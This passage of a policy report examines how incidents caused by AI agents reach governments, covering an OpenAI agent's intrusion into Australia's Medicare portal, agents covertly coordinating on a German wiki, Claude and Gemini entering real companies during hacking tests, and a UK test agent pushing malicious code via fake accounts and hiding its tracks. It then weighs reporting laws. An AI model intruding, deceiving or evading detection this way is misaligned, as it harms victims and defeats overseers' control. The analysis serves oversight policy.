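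OpenAI's review also found activity at the health and welfare institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His description was probably too generous, given the failed attempt at the institute. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural.

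### From the break-in to the prime minister

Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates in Australian time. The 1 September meeting comes from Guardian Australia's reporting, as relayed by Antena 3's Romanian article *Culmea ironiei*.

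| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Marles, and the subject does not come up | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
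| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The 84 days run from 18 June, the US date when the agent gained access, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. In a single time zone the gap is 83 days, but no one in government read the email until the 84th day.

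OpenAI sent its five-paragraph email to an address that was meant for public tip-offs about security flaws and was checked once a day. Its security team described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, which was accurate but made an intrusion sound like a researcher's helpful discovery. Services Australia treated it as one and spent Monday 14 September checking that the flaw was real. The agency has an operations centre that works day and night, but the centre's analysts did not work on the case until that Monday night, four days after the email arrived.

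The email also seems to have been wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of this, but by the end of September, according to Anews, the company was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. An agency that believed the email would have had less reason to change its passwords.

Onward routing was also slow. The message took a few days to reach the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which leads the country's cyber defence. Officials then briefed a minister and then the prime minister, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned at about the same time as the prime minister's office. Meanwhile, government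 staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

Earlier notice could have let the government fix the flaw sooner, although it could not have stopped the agent, which had finished its work in June. OpenAI knew of a way into a government server for at least 29 days before it told the owner, and the flaw was still there on 15 September. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Nobody has reported that anyone else exploited this flaw.

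### What the agency's monitoring missed

Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The portal's refusals might have prompted an alert, but public websites reject odd requests all the time, so one agent's repeated attempts would be easy to overlook.

The portal was also an old system, and officials had been warned about such systems. In May, a month before the break-in, ASD urged government bodies to replace or isolate outdated technology because frontier AI was shortening the time attackers need (Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*). The national audit office had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*). After the breach, the minister responsible asked for the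 portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, and the government ordered departments to review their outdated systems (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)).

### Duties that fall on the victim

Several Australian laws require organisations to report breaches, but none fits a developer whose own AI agent is the intruder.

The Privacy Act can apply to foreign companies that do business in Australia, such as OpenAI. It requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. The portal contained no personal information, and Services Australia held its data. If the agent had copied patient records, Services Australia would have had to give that notice, but it did not know about the intrusion until September.

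Critical infrastructure law has the same weakness. It requires operators of assets such as power grids and hospitals to report cyber incidents that affect their own assets. If the agent had entered a hospital's network, the hospital would have had to report it. The newer Cyber Security Act requires companies to report ransomware payments but otherwise relies on voluntary reports. It limits what officials may do with volunteered information, a protection known as limited use.

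The criminal law is less clear. The main offences for unauthorised computer access require a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this. Marles said in September that the case "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could have reported it. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but neither a court nor the police have examined the question.

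Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that policymakers should consider enforcing existing computer intrusion laws before writing new ones. A prosecution might deter other developers, but it would not create a duty to warn the victim.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, which explains why the discovery took until August. The company attributed the next four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts".

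Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would waste a foreign government's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, and its checks did not prevent the apparent mistake about credentials. In early September, after reports about the German wiki that its agents had used, the company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) quotes it as saying it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide". Within days, OpenAI notified Australia through a public inbox.

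Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon admitted the company should have told those affected much earlier. Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked whether staff had used AI to write the email, and Kwon said he did not think so but would check. Two days later, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, although people had checked the final text and sent it. Telephoning ASD would have mattered far more than whether a person or AI drafted the email.

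Albanese has harshly criticized the delay. But he also said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The company has promised technical help for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts.

### The 18 recommendations

The government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review on 10 November and accepted them all. It did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot read the review's explanation of why the email took nine days to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

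Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such a duty would cover far more than California's list of critical safety incidents, since the Medicare break-in would count even though it injured no one. The duty has not been adopted, although some press reports, such as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, say it has. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

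Albanese has said national AI standards due by the end of 2026 will prescribe a proper way to notify the government. He also plans a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and a bill in 2027. The deadline for companies to report is undecided. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents.

Recommendations 4 and 8 could conflict. Recommendation 4 proposes protecting developers who report incidents and near misses, much as limited use protects companies now. Recommendation 8 suggests making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A developer may decide not to report a near miss if the report could become evidence of that offence, so Australia may need to bar the use of these reports in court, as CIRCIA does.

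### Relying on someone else's developers

Like most countries, Australia buys its most capable AI models from companies abroad. The Medicare case is therefore a reasonable test of what governments in that position can count on.

OpenAI gave notice out of goodwill, not because any law made it do so. It sells its products in Australia and had good reasons to repair the relationship. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses when to do it, and it is likely to be slowest when the news is embarrassing or its lawyers are worried about prosecution.

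Relying on a foreign recipient such as Cal OES or the European Commission would have been worse, because neither is required to warn Australia. Cal OES was not entitled to a report of this break-in, and if it had received one, it could have chosen not to pass it on to the US federal government, let alone the Australian government. The Commission may share confidential reports with governments outside the EU only under a suitable agreement.

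Australia has a strong channel that most countries lack. ASD belongs to the Five Eyes partnership with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which routinely exchange intelligence. On 22 June, three days after the break-in, the partners warned in ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) that AI was rapidly increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. The partnership could have passed on news of the Medicare portal break-in within hours, but only if an American agency had known about it, and no federal law required OpenAI to tell one.

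The network of AI safety institutes is a weaker channel for emergencies. Governments launched it in 2024 to cooperate on research and methods for testing models, and its members have no duty to warn one another about incidents. A warning could now reach Australia through the American member, the NIST centre, if a developer chose to report an incident and the centre chose to pass the report on.

The government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, which the prime minister's department issued on the day the breach became public, mention Australian work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents. Such standards would help smaller countries most, since few have a Five Eyes partner to call, but they will take years to negotiate.

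If Australian law required developers to report these incidents, the government could fine companies that sell in Australia for failing to do so, rather than rely on their goodwill. The duty would need to begin when a developer learns that its agent has entered an Australian system, even if it is still investigating, and the law would need to name an office that reads its messages at night. A developer with no customers or staff in Australia would be much harder to punish, so the government would still have to detect intrusions by that developer's agents itself.

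## Incidents first seen by victims, customers, cloud providers and users

Reporting deadlines in California and the EU start running only when the developer learns of an incident or, in the EU, suspects that its model was involved in one. Someone else may notice first, such as a website owner whose server slows down, a business whose AI product fails, a cloud company that receives a complaint, or a user whose agent deletes the wrong files. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 of the AI Act requires these outsiders to report anything. They can probably start the deadline running by notifying the developer, if they can work out which developer to contact.

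### Websites with unexplained visitors

In May 2026, the Wikidata Query Service, which answers database queries about the facts behind Wikipedia, had a partial outage. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the service, gave a possible cause in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). The service had received hundreds of thousands of queries from agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. The agents also made millions of automated requests to the foundation's other services, edited wiki pages (mostly in test areas), and tried unsuccessfully to misuse a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data.

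The Wikimedia Foundation knew about the outage in May but looked for rogue agents only after other organisations had disclosed similar visits. Bots already account for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic, so a few more would not have stood out. Even with its own security team, it found the activity hard to attribute. OpenAI thanked the foundation for its "detailed findings", according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026), and the two are analysing the activity together. OpenAI has not independently verified the link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. The foundation mentions no earlier notice from OpenAI and no report to a public authority.

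A smaller site has even less chance of identifying its visitors. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Thousands of edits then arrived within weeks, and the site's moderator deleted much of the material. Such cleanup is routine, but it removes evidence an investigator would need. Outside researchers made the case public. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Volunteers then kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

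Any of these victims can call the police or a national cyber agency, but only some are entitled to a reply. An EU power company covered by the NIS2 directive should normally get a quick reply from its national cyber response team, while the moderator of a hobby wiki usually has no right to one.

### Tests that reached real companies

Outsiders do not always notice an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests run with Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a sealed network, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected to the internet. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude entered the real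 company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic's post does not mention any public authority, although European Commission officials later said the company had told them before going public. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

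The first notices went out four days after the review began, which is quick, especially compared with the 84 days Australia waited. But Anthropic could have sent a two-line warning on the Friday. By then some victims had gone three months or more without knowing, and an intruder with access could still do harm over the weekend.

Irregular's tests for other developers had the same fault. On 4 August OpenAI said its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Meta disclosed an incident that month and said it involved neither an escape from a sealed environment nor a sophisticated cyberattack. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), which relays Meta's statement, does not identify the organisation affected or anyone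 Meta told.

Google's case took the longest to become public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' protected systems in May, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 18 September. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and Google says it made sure the three companies knew. In Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, a spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, but did not specify which.

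The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had decided the incidents "did not require public disclosure". ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini stopped itself in each case. Google's position is defensible if the victims and the right authorities were told promptly, since they can be notified without publicity. But outsiders cannot check whether they were, and Gemini's stopping does not change the fact that it entered other companies' systems.

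By late July, a single contractor knew about incidents involving four of the largest AI developers. No official in California was entitled to that information, because SB 53 puts no duty on contractors and the developers did not have to report the incidents when nobody had been hurt. The act also leaves open whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's discovery, which would matter if a contractor found something serious and was slow to pass it on.

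### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran models from several companies on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards deliberately off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

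In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the software, rejected it. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 34.5 hours and that the agent tried to cover its tracks after a person flagged the code. AISI shut down every run within an hour of its own first alert, on the morning of 28 July, so people outside AISI almost certainly spotted the problem first.

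They could not have known that they were dealing with a government test. They could reject the code and complain to GitHub, which hosted the project, but they had no reason to contact AISI. AISI was alerted when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. It told GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had approached. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

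| Incident | First to notice | Notice to those affected | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude tests, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July | About three to four months for the earliest |
| Gemini tests, May | Irregular told Google in late July | Date not given | At least seven weeks |
| Traffic to Wikimedia, May | Wikimedia, after the event | None mentioned; it announced its own findings on 5 October | More than four months |
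| AISI tests, 25–28 July | People on the open-source project, then AISI | By 4 August for GitHub | Ten days at most |

AISI was fastest because it was both running the models and watching its own network. Anthropic and Google depended on someone going back through old records.

### Deployers under the AI Act

AISI was in much the same position as a deployer. Deployers can see what a system does to their own customers or patients, often before its maker can. The EU's AI Act makes use of this, but only for high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public services. These rules have not yet taken effect.

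Once they do, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the system's provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must report to the authority in the provider's place, within the Act's deadlines. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must also tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. This last duty applies before anyone is hurt, so it is broader than almost everything on California's list.

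Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients and a nurse notices that it keeps putting people with stroke symptoms at the bottom. The hospital would have to suspend the software and report the risk even if staff had caught every mistake. It would not have to work out why the software failed, which it probably couldn't do.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a provider's report of a serious incident. The same deadline may not apply to a deployer's report when the provider is available, so a hospital might still wait for the provider to file. Seven days is slow for a dangerous medical product, but at least the authority has a deadline. The American state laws put no comparable duty on deployers.

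The main gap in Europe is that companies using AI have to report incidents only if the system is high-risk. A company that lets a general-purpose agent manage its computers is usually not using a high-risk system, so if the agent attacks a supplier, the company has no duty under these rules to tell anyone. It can complain to the developer, which may then have to report under Article 55.

### What a cloud company can trace

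Cloud companies rent out the computers on which most frontier models run. They can see who pays for a machine, how much computing it uses and which internet addresses it contacts. They don't normally look at what customers do on it, and encryption often prevents them from doing so. They can therefore see less of an agent's behaviour than the developer can, but unlike most victims, they can connect an internet address to a customer.

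The German wiki case shows how a cloud provider could help identify the source of an incident. According to ICT Business, the researchers traced about 98.5% of the agents' edits to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. Anyone can rent a machine on Azure, so the IP addresses alone did not prove that the agents were OpenAI's, but Microsoft could presumably have checked who was renting the machines.

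In the fictional Larkfield case, suppose that a technician at the water utility notices the agent's 2 a.m. login at 8 a.m. that Saturday. She can cut off remote access, but she does not know who the intruder is or whether it has reached other utilities. She looks up the login's address and finds that it belongs to a cloud company. If somebody there called Larkfield within the hour, Larkfield could stop the agent two days earlier than it did in the original case. But the technician can reach the cloud company only through a web complaint form, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the company to read her complaint that weekend.

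Some hosts act without knowing who is responsible. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it, including one at a security company. The removal stopped the package from spreading but did not lead anyone to the test that produced it. Anthropic found the incident in its own records and then told PyPI.

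The mildest new duty legislators could place on cloud companies would be to pass a credible complaint about an intrusion to the customer within hours, and to a named cyber agency if the customer doesn't respond. American law has a comparable rule for child sexual abuse material, which online services must report once they know of it but do not have to search for. Such a rule can tempt companies not to look, but here the complaint itself would inform them. A stricter duty to watch customers' machines for rogue agents would be much harder to justify, because it would mean inspecting the work of hospitals, banks and newspapers to find a few agents that had escaped from tests.

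Cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and one of its hosts, and any cloud company would hesitate to report one of its biggest customers. This is a good reason to require that complaints about frontier developers also go to an agency.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. As with stolen weights, they receive no logs from the copies and cannot switch them off. SB 53 applies to such a developer if it trained the model with computing power above the law's threshold, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. The duty to report therefore exists in both California and the EU, but the developer will usually learn of an incident from the news, if at all.

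Victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used, because the intrusion itself does not identify it. In July, Hugging Face thought its intruder might be running on an open-weight model, but it was not. An attacker who uses an open-weight model against a hospital has the logs but will not send them to Cal OES.

A report to the developer would also achieve less than usual, because the developer could warn other users or improve its next model but could not recall the one already in circulation. The cloud company can stop the harm if the attacker is renting its machines, and otherwise the police can. For these models, it makes more sense for a victim to go straight to a cyber agency, which can decide whether the developer needs to know.

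### Individual users

A user sees only their own conversations, or what an agent does on their own computer, but these can still reveal incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 cases of what it called scheming by AI models from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Claw Times (2026), a small site that relays the Guardian's reporting. In one case, an agent published a blog post attacking a person who had blocked it from doing something.

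The study's count is nearly twice the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025. The two counts use different definitions, and social media posts can be exaggerated or invented, so the comparison proves little about how often models misbehave. It does suggest that many users publicly describe incidents that never reach a database or an official.

Users can also write to the developer, but the Code of Practice gives them no right to a reply, and whistleblower protections do not cover them. They are the group most likely to be mistaken about what happened, because a chatbot's output may state that it deleted a file or contacted the police when it did neither.

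### Portals and databases

Cal OES may leave the public's reports unreviewed, and outsiders may not have the information its portal requires. In CounselStack's copy of SB 53, developers and the public use the same reporting mechanism, which must include the reasons an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with a developer's internal use of a model. The Wikimedia Foundation could not have answered the second question in May because it did not know that the visitors were AI agents. Cal OES could fix this by accepting "unknown" as an answer and asking outsiders for details they do know, such as the time, the traffic's source address and whether the traffic has stopped.

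Public reports may also be missing from the state's annual summary, since the state will not count reports that nobody opens. It could easily add the number of unread public reports to the summary, which would show whether the channel works.

The public AI Incident Database relies mainly on published news reports that people submit to its editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers and classifies news stories. Both pick up an incident after journalists have found it, which for the German wiki was two months after the agents' last known edits. Neither has a duty officer, a confidential way to handle a live intrusion or any power over a developer.

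Entries in the OECD's monitor also need careful reading. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) are both entries for the German wiki incident on 4 September. One is classified under robustness and digital security and the other under transparency, so an analyst counting entries would count the incident twice. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the entry on Anthropic's three break-ins, is labelled as AI-generated and carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The monitor may be good enough for spotting broad trends, but a water utility dealing with an intruder should seek help elsewhere.

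### Borrowing from software security

Security researchers have long reported flaws privately to the software's maker, given it time to produce a fix, often about 90 days, and then published. If several makers' products share the flaw, a neutral coordinator can tell all of them at once. AI developers could accept reports about their models in the same way, and promise not to sue or ban people who look for flaws in good faith.

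One fault affected several developers, and in July the contractor, Irregular, told them all within days. A formal system would have added a coordinator outside the industry, who could have checked that all the victims were told too.

But flaw disclosure assumes there is time to keep a flaw secret while somebody prepares a fix, which is wrong when an agent is still inside a hospital's network. It also works poorly for a model's behaviour, which a developer may be unable to correct with a single update. Flaw disclosures and incident reports are also easy to confuse, as Services Australia's handling of OpenAI's email showed. Whoever runs a shared channel would need to ask first whether a real system has already been affected.

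### Noise, confidentiality and cost

The most serious objection to reports from outsiders is that there would be far too many. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into a single company's application. If each owner had filed a report, officials would have received thousands of complaints about routine-looking traffic and only one about an actual intrusion. Most of the complaints would also have been impossible to attribute to a developer. This is a strong argument against making victims report every suspected agent, and probably against relying on a public portal as the main source of warnings.

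Confidentiality, however, keeps useful reports from circulating. Victims may not want customers to know that they failed to notice an intruder. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved, and the researchers who studied the German wiki published a redacted version because its server logs exposed internet addresses. A cyber agency, unlike a public database, can handle such details in private.

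Outsiders already have to search old logs for visits that the developer could identify from its own records. The Wikimedia Foundation complains that this burden reaches smaller organisations, and asks for AI systems that website owners can easily identify. This would help more than another reporting form, because a site that recognised a developer's agents by their label could block them or complain to the right company on the first day. An escaped agent might drop the label, so developers should also publish the internet addresses they use for testing, or at least give them to a trusted coordinator.

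AI companies should also have to tell the owner of an affected system, when asked, whether their AI was responsible. In most cases a company could reply within a day by searching its records for the site's address. It would need to check that the person asking controls the site, since an attacker might otherwise use the service to learn what had happened to a rival. Searching the records of billions of runs costs money, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both already had to do something like it on their own, months late.

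## Sector regulators and the makers of the underlying models

Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles collected incident reports long before anyone passed a law on frontier AI. If an AI product injures a patient or crashes a car, the report usually goes to one of these regulators. But the product may run on a general model from another company, the upstream provider. Only the upstream provider can correct a fault in that model for everyone who uses it, and a regulator that deals with the finished product may never tell the provider about the fault.

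### Device reports in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. Under the rule that FindLaw reproduces, a hospital has ten working days to report a device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, if it knows who that is. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, so the FDA may learn of an injury about six weeks after the hospital does. The manufacturer's deadline is five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

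Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA therefore receives reports of many of the near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out.

Under eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me*, device importers must send the manufacturer a copy of any report of a death or serious injury. The rules do not require the manufacturer to tell the company that supplied a component about the harm.

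The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Every report lacked the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Companies had classified two events as deaths, but according to the reports, something other than the device caused each death.

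Reviewers often cannot tell from a report whether the AI contributed. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 108 potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to decide.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a dispute over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since. The system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong. That may be true, but the reports cannot establish whether the system was at fault.

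Most devices in these studies were narrow tools, such as an app that reads blood sugar levels, so the studies provide little direct evidence about general models. But if reviewers cannot tell whether a product's own software was at fault, they are unlikely to trace an error to a model that someone else supplied.

Corrections also take time. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The FDA has also lost some of the people who could investigate. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left in early 2025. The health department says the agency is still recruiting.

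### Whether a report can name the model

The FDA's form has fields for the device's brand name, manufacturer, and model and serial numbers, but none for a general AI model inside the device. Manufacturers also choose from standard problem codes, some of which cover software, but these codes do not identify who made the software. A manufacturer can name the upstream provider in its written account of the event, but nothing prompts it to do so, and the published version may omit the name because the FDA redacts trade secrets.

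The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its advisers, explains that companies do not usually create general models for a single product or intend them as medical devices. A different company usually adapts the model. A tool that finds tumours in biopsy images could share a general model with a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

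In July 2025, the FDA wrote on its public list of AI devices that it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that contain general models. A tag would help an analyst only if it gave the model's name and version, since two devices that both contain a general model may have nothing else in common.

The FDA can press a device manufacturer to correct or recall a product, but its power over the provider of the general model inside that product is much less clear if the model is not itself a device.

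### Crash reports for automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a better arrangement for suppliers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers systems that drive a car themselves, as well as those that steer and control speed together while a person supervises. A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact and any of these things happened:

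- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user;
- an air bag went off;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the system was one that drives the car itself.

Companies report less serious crashes involving those self-driving systems monthly. The five-day period for reporting more serious crashes starts even if the company has only seen an unverified news story, so there is little room to argue about when it "discovered" the crash.

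Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this limit forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also called NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. In May 2026, the agency considered 14 public comments and kept the five-day limit that had replaced the one-day limit.

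NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from roughly 110 companies. It says most incidents take about 15 minutes to review, though some take much longer. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take little more than one full-time employee. This should reassure any office worried about receiving too many AI incident reports, provided its form is equally specific.

The order applies to companies that supply driving software and components as well as to carmakers. Nvidia, Mobileye, Qualcomm and Bosch are on its list. A supplier that hears of a crash involving its equipment must report it or make sure another company has. If a carmaker used a general model to drive its cars, NHTSA could probably extend the order to the model's developer by adding that company to the list, because the order counts software as vehicle equipment.

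NHTSA also collects some of the information that would reveal a shared cause. Its form asks for the version of the driving system, and companies can cite the number of another report on the same crash. They may ask the agency to keep confidential the version, the written account, and whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, though NHTSA still sees all three. But two carmakers may sell the same supplier's software under different names, so the version field will not always show the connection.

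The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act on the incident reports it receives, because it can investigate defects and order recalls. It can also seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each reporting violation. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports to the agency. Cruise later recalled its fleet and paid a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. California's motor vehicle department acted sooner, suspending Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash. Federal recall powers are strong, but an agency has to establish a defect before it can force a recall.

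### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. If the provider does not know where that was, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* tells it to go by the place of business of the organisation using the system. The provider has two days to report a critical infrastructure failure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases, deadlines that the Code of Practice borrowed. The two-day limit also covers a serious incident that breaches people's rights across several countries. The provider can send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. The authority then has seven days to act, and must notify the Commission immediately.

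None of this applies yet, because legislators postponed Article 73, which was due to take effect in August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

Even then, Article 73 will not cover most of the incidents that the FDA and NHTSA hear about. For medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so injury reports will still go through the EU's medical device rules. It does not cover cars or aircraft. Water and energy companies will mostly report under the EU's laws on network security and critical services. An official who wanted to see every dangerous error by one general model would have to search several reporting systems.

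Article 73 also has a rule about evidence that poorly fits products built on general models. A provider may not alter its system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes until it has informed the authorities. The draft guidance gives software updates and modified logs as examples. But the upstream provider usually runs the model on its own computers and may replace it that same week for unrelated reasons, so the product's maker could follow the rule and still be unable to reproduce the error.

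The draft does not require a product's maker to tell the upstream provider about an incident. The Commission could tell the provider, since it receives every national notice and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models. But the draft's entire entry on the Commission's role reads "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System", and it does not mention passing notices to the AI Office.

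### Duties to tell a supplier

Under the AI Act, information mostly flows from model developers and other suppliers to the companies that build on their products. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, so that the provider gets the information and help it needs to comply. The agreement could also require the provider to report faults to the supplier, but the Act does not require this.

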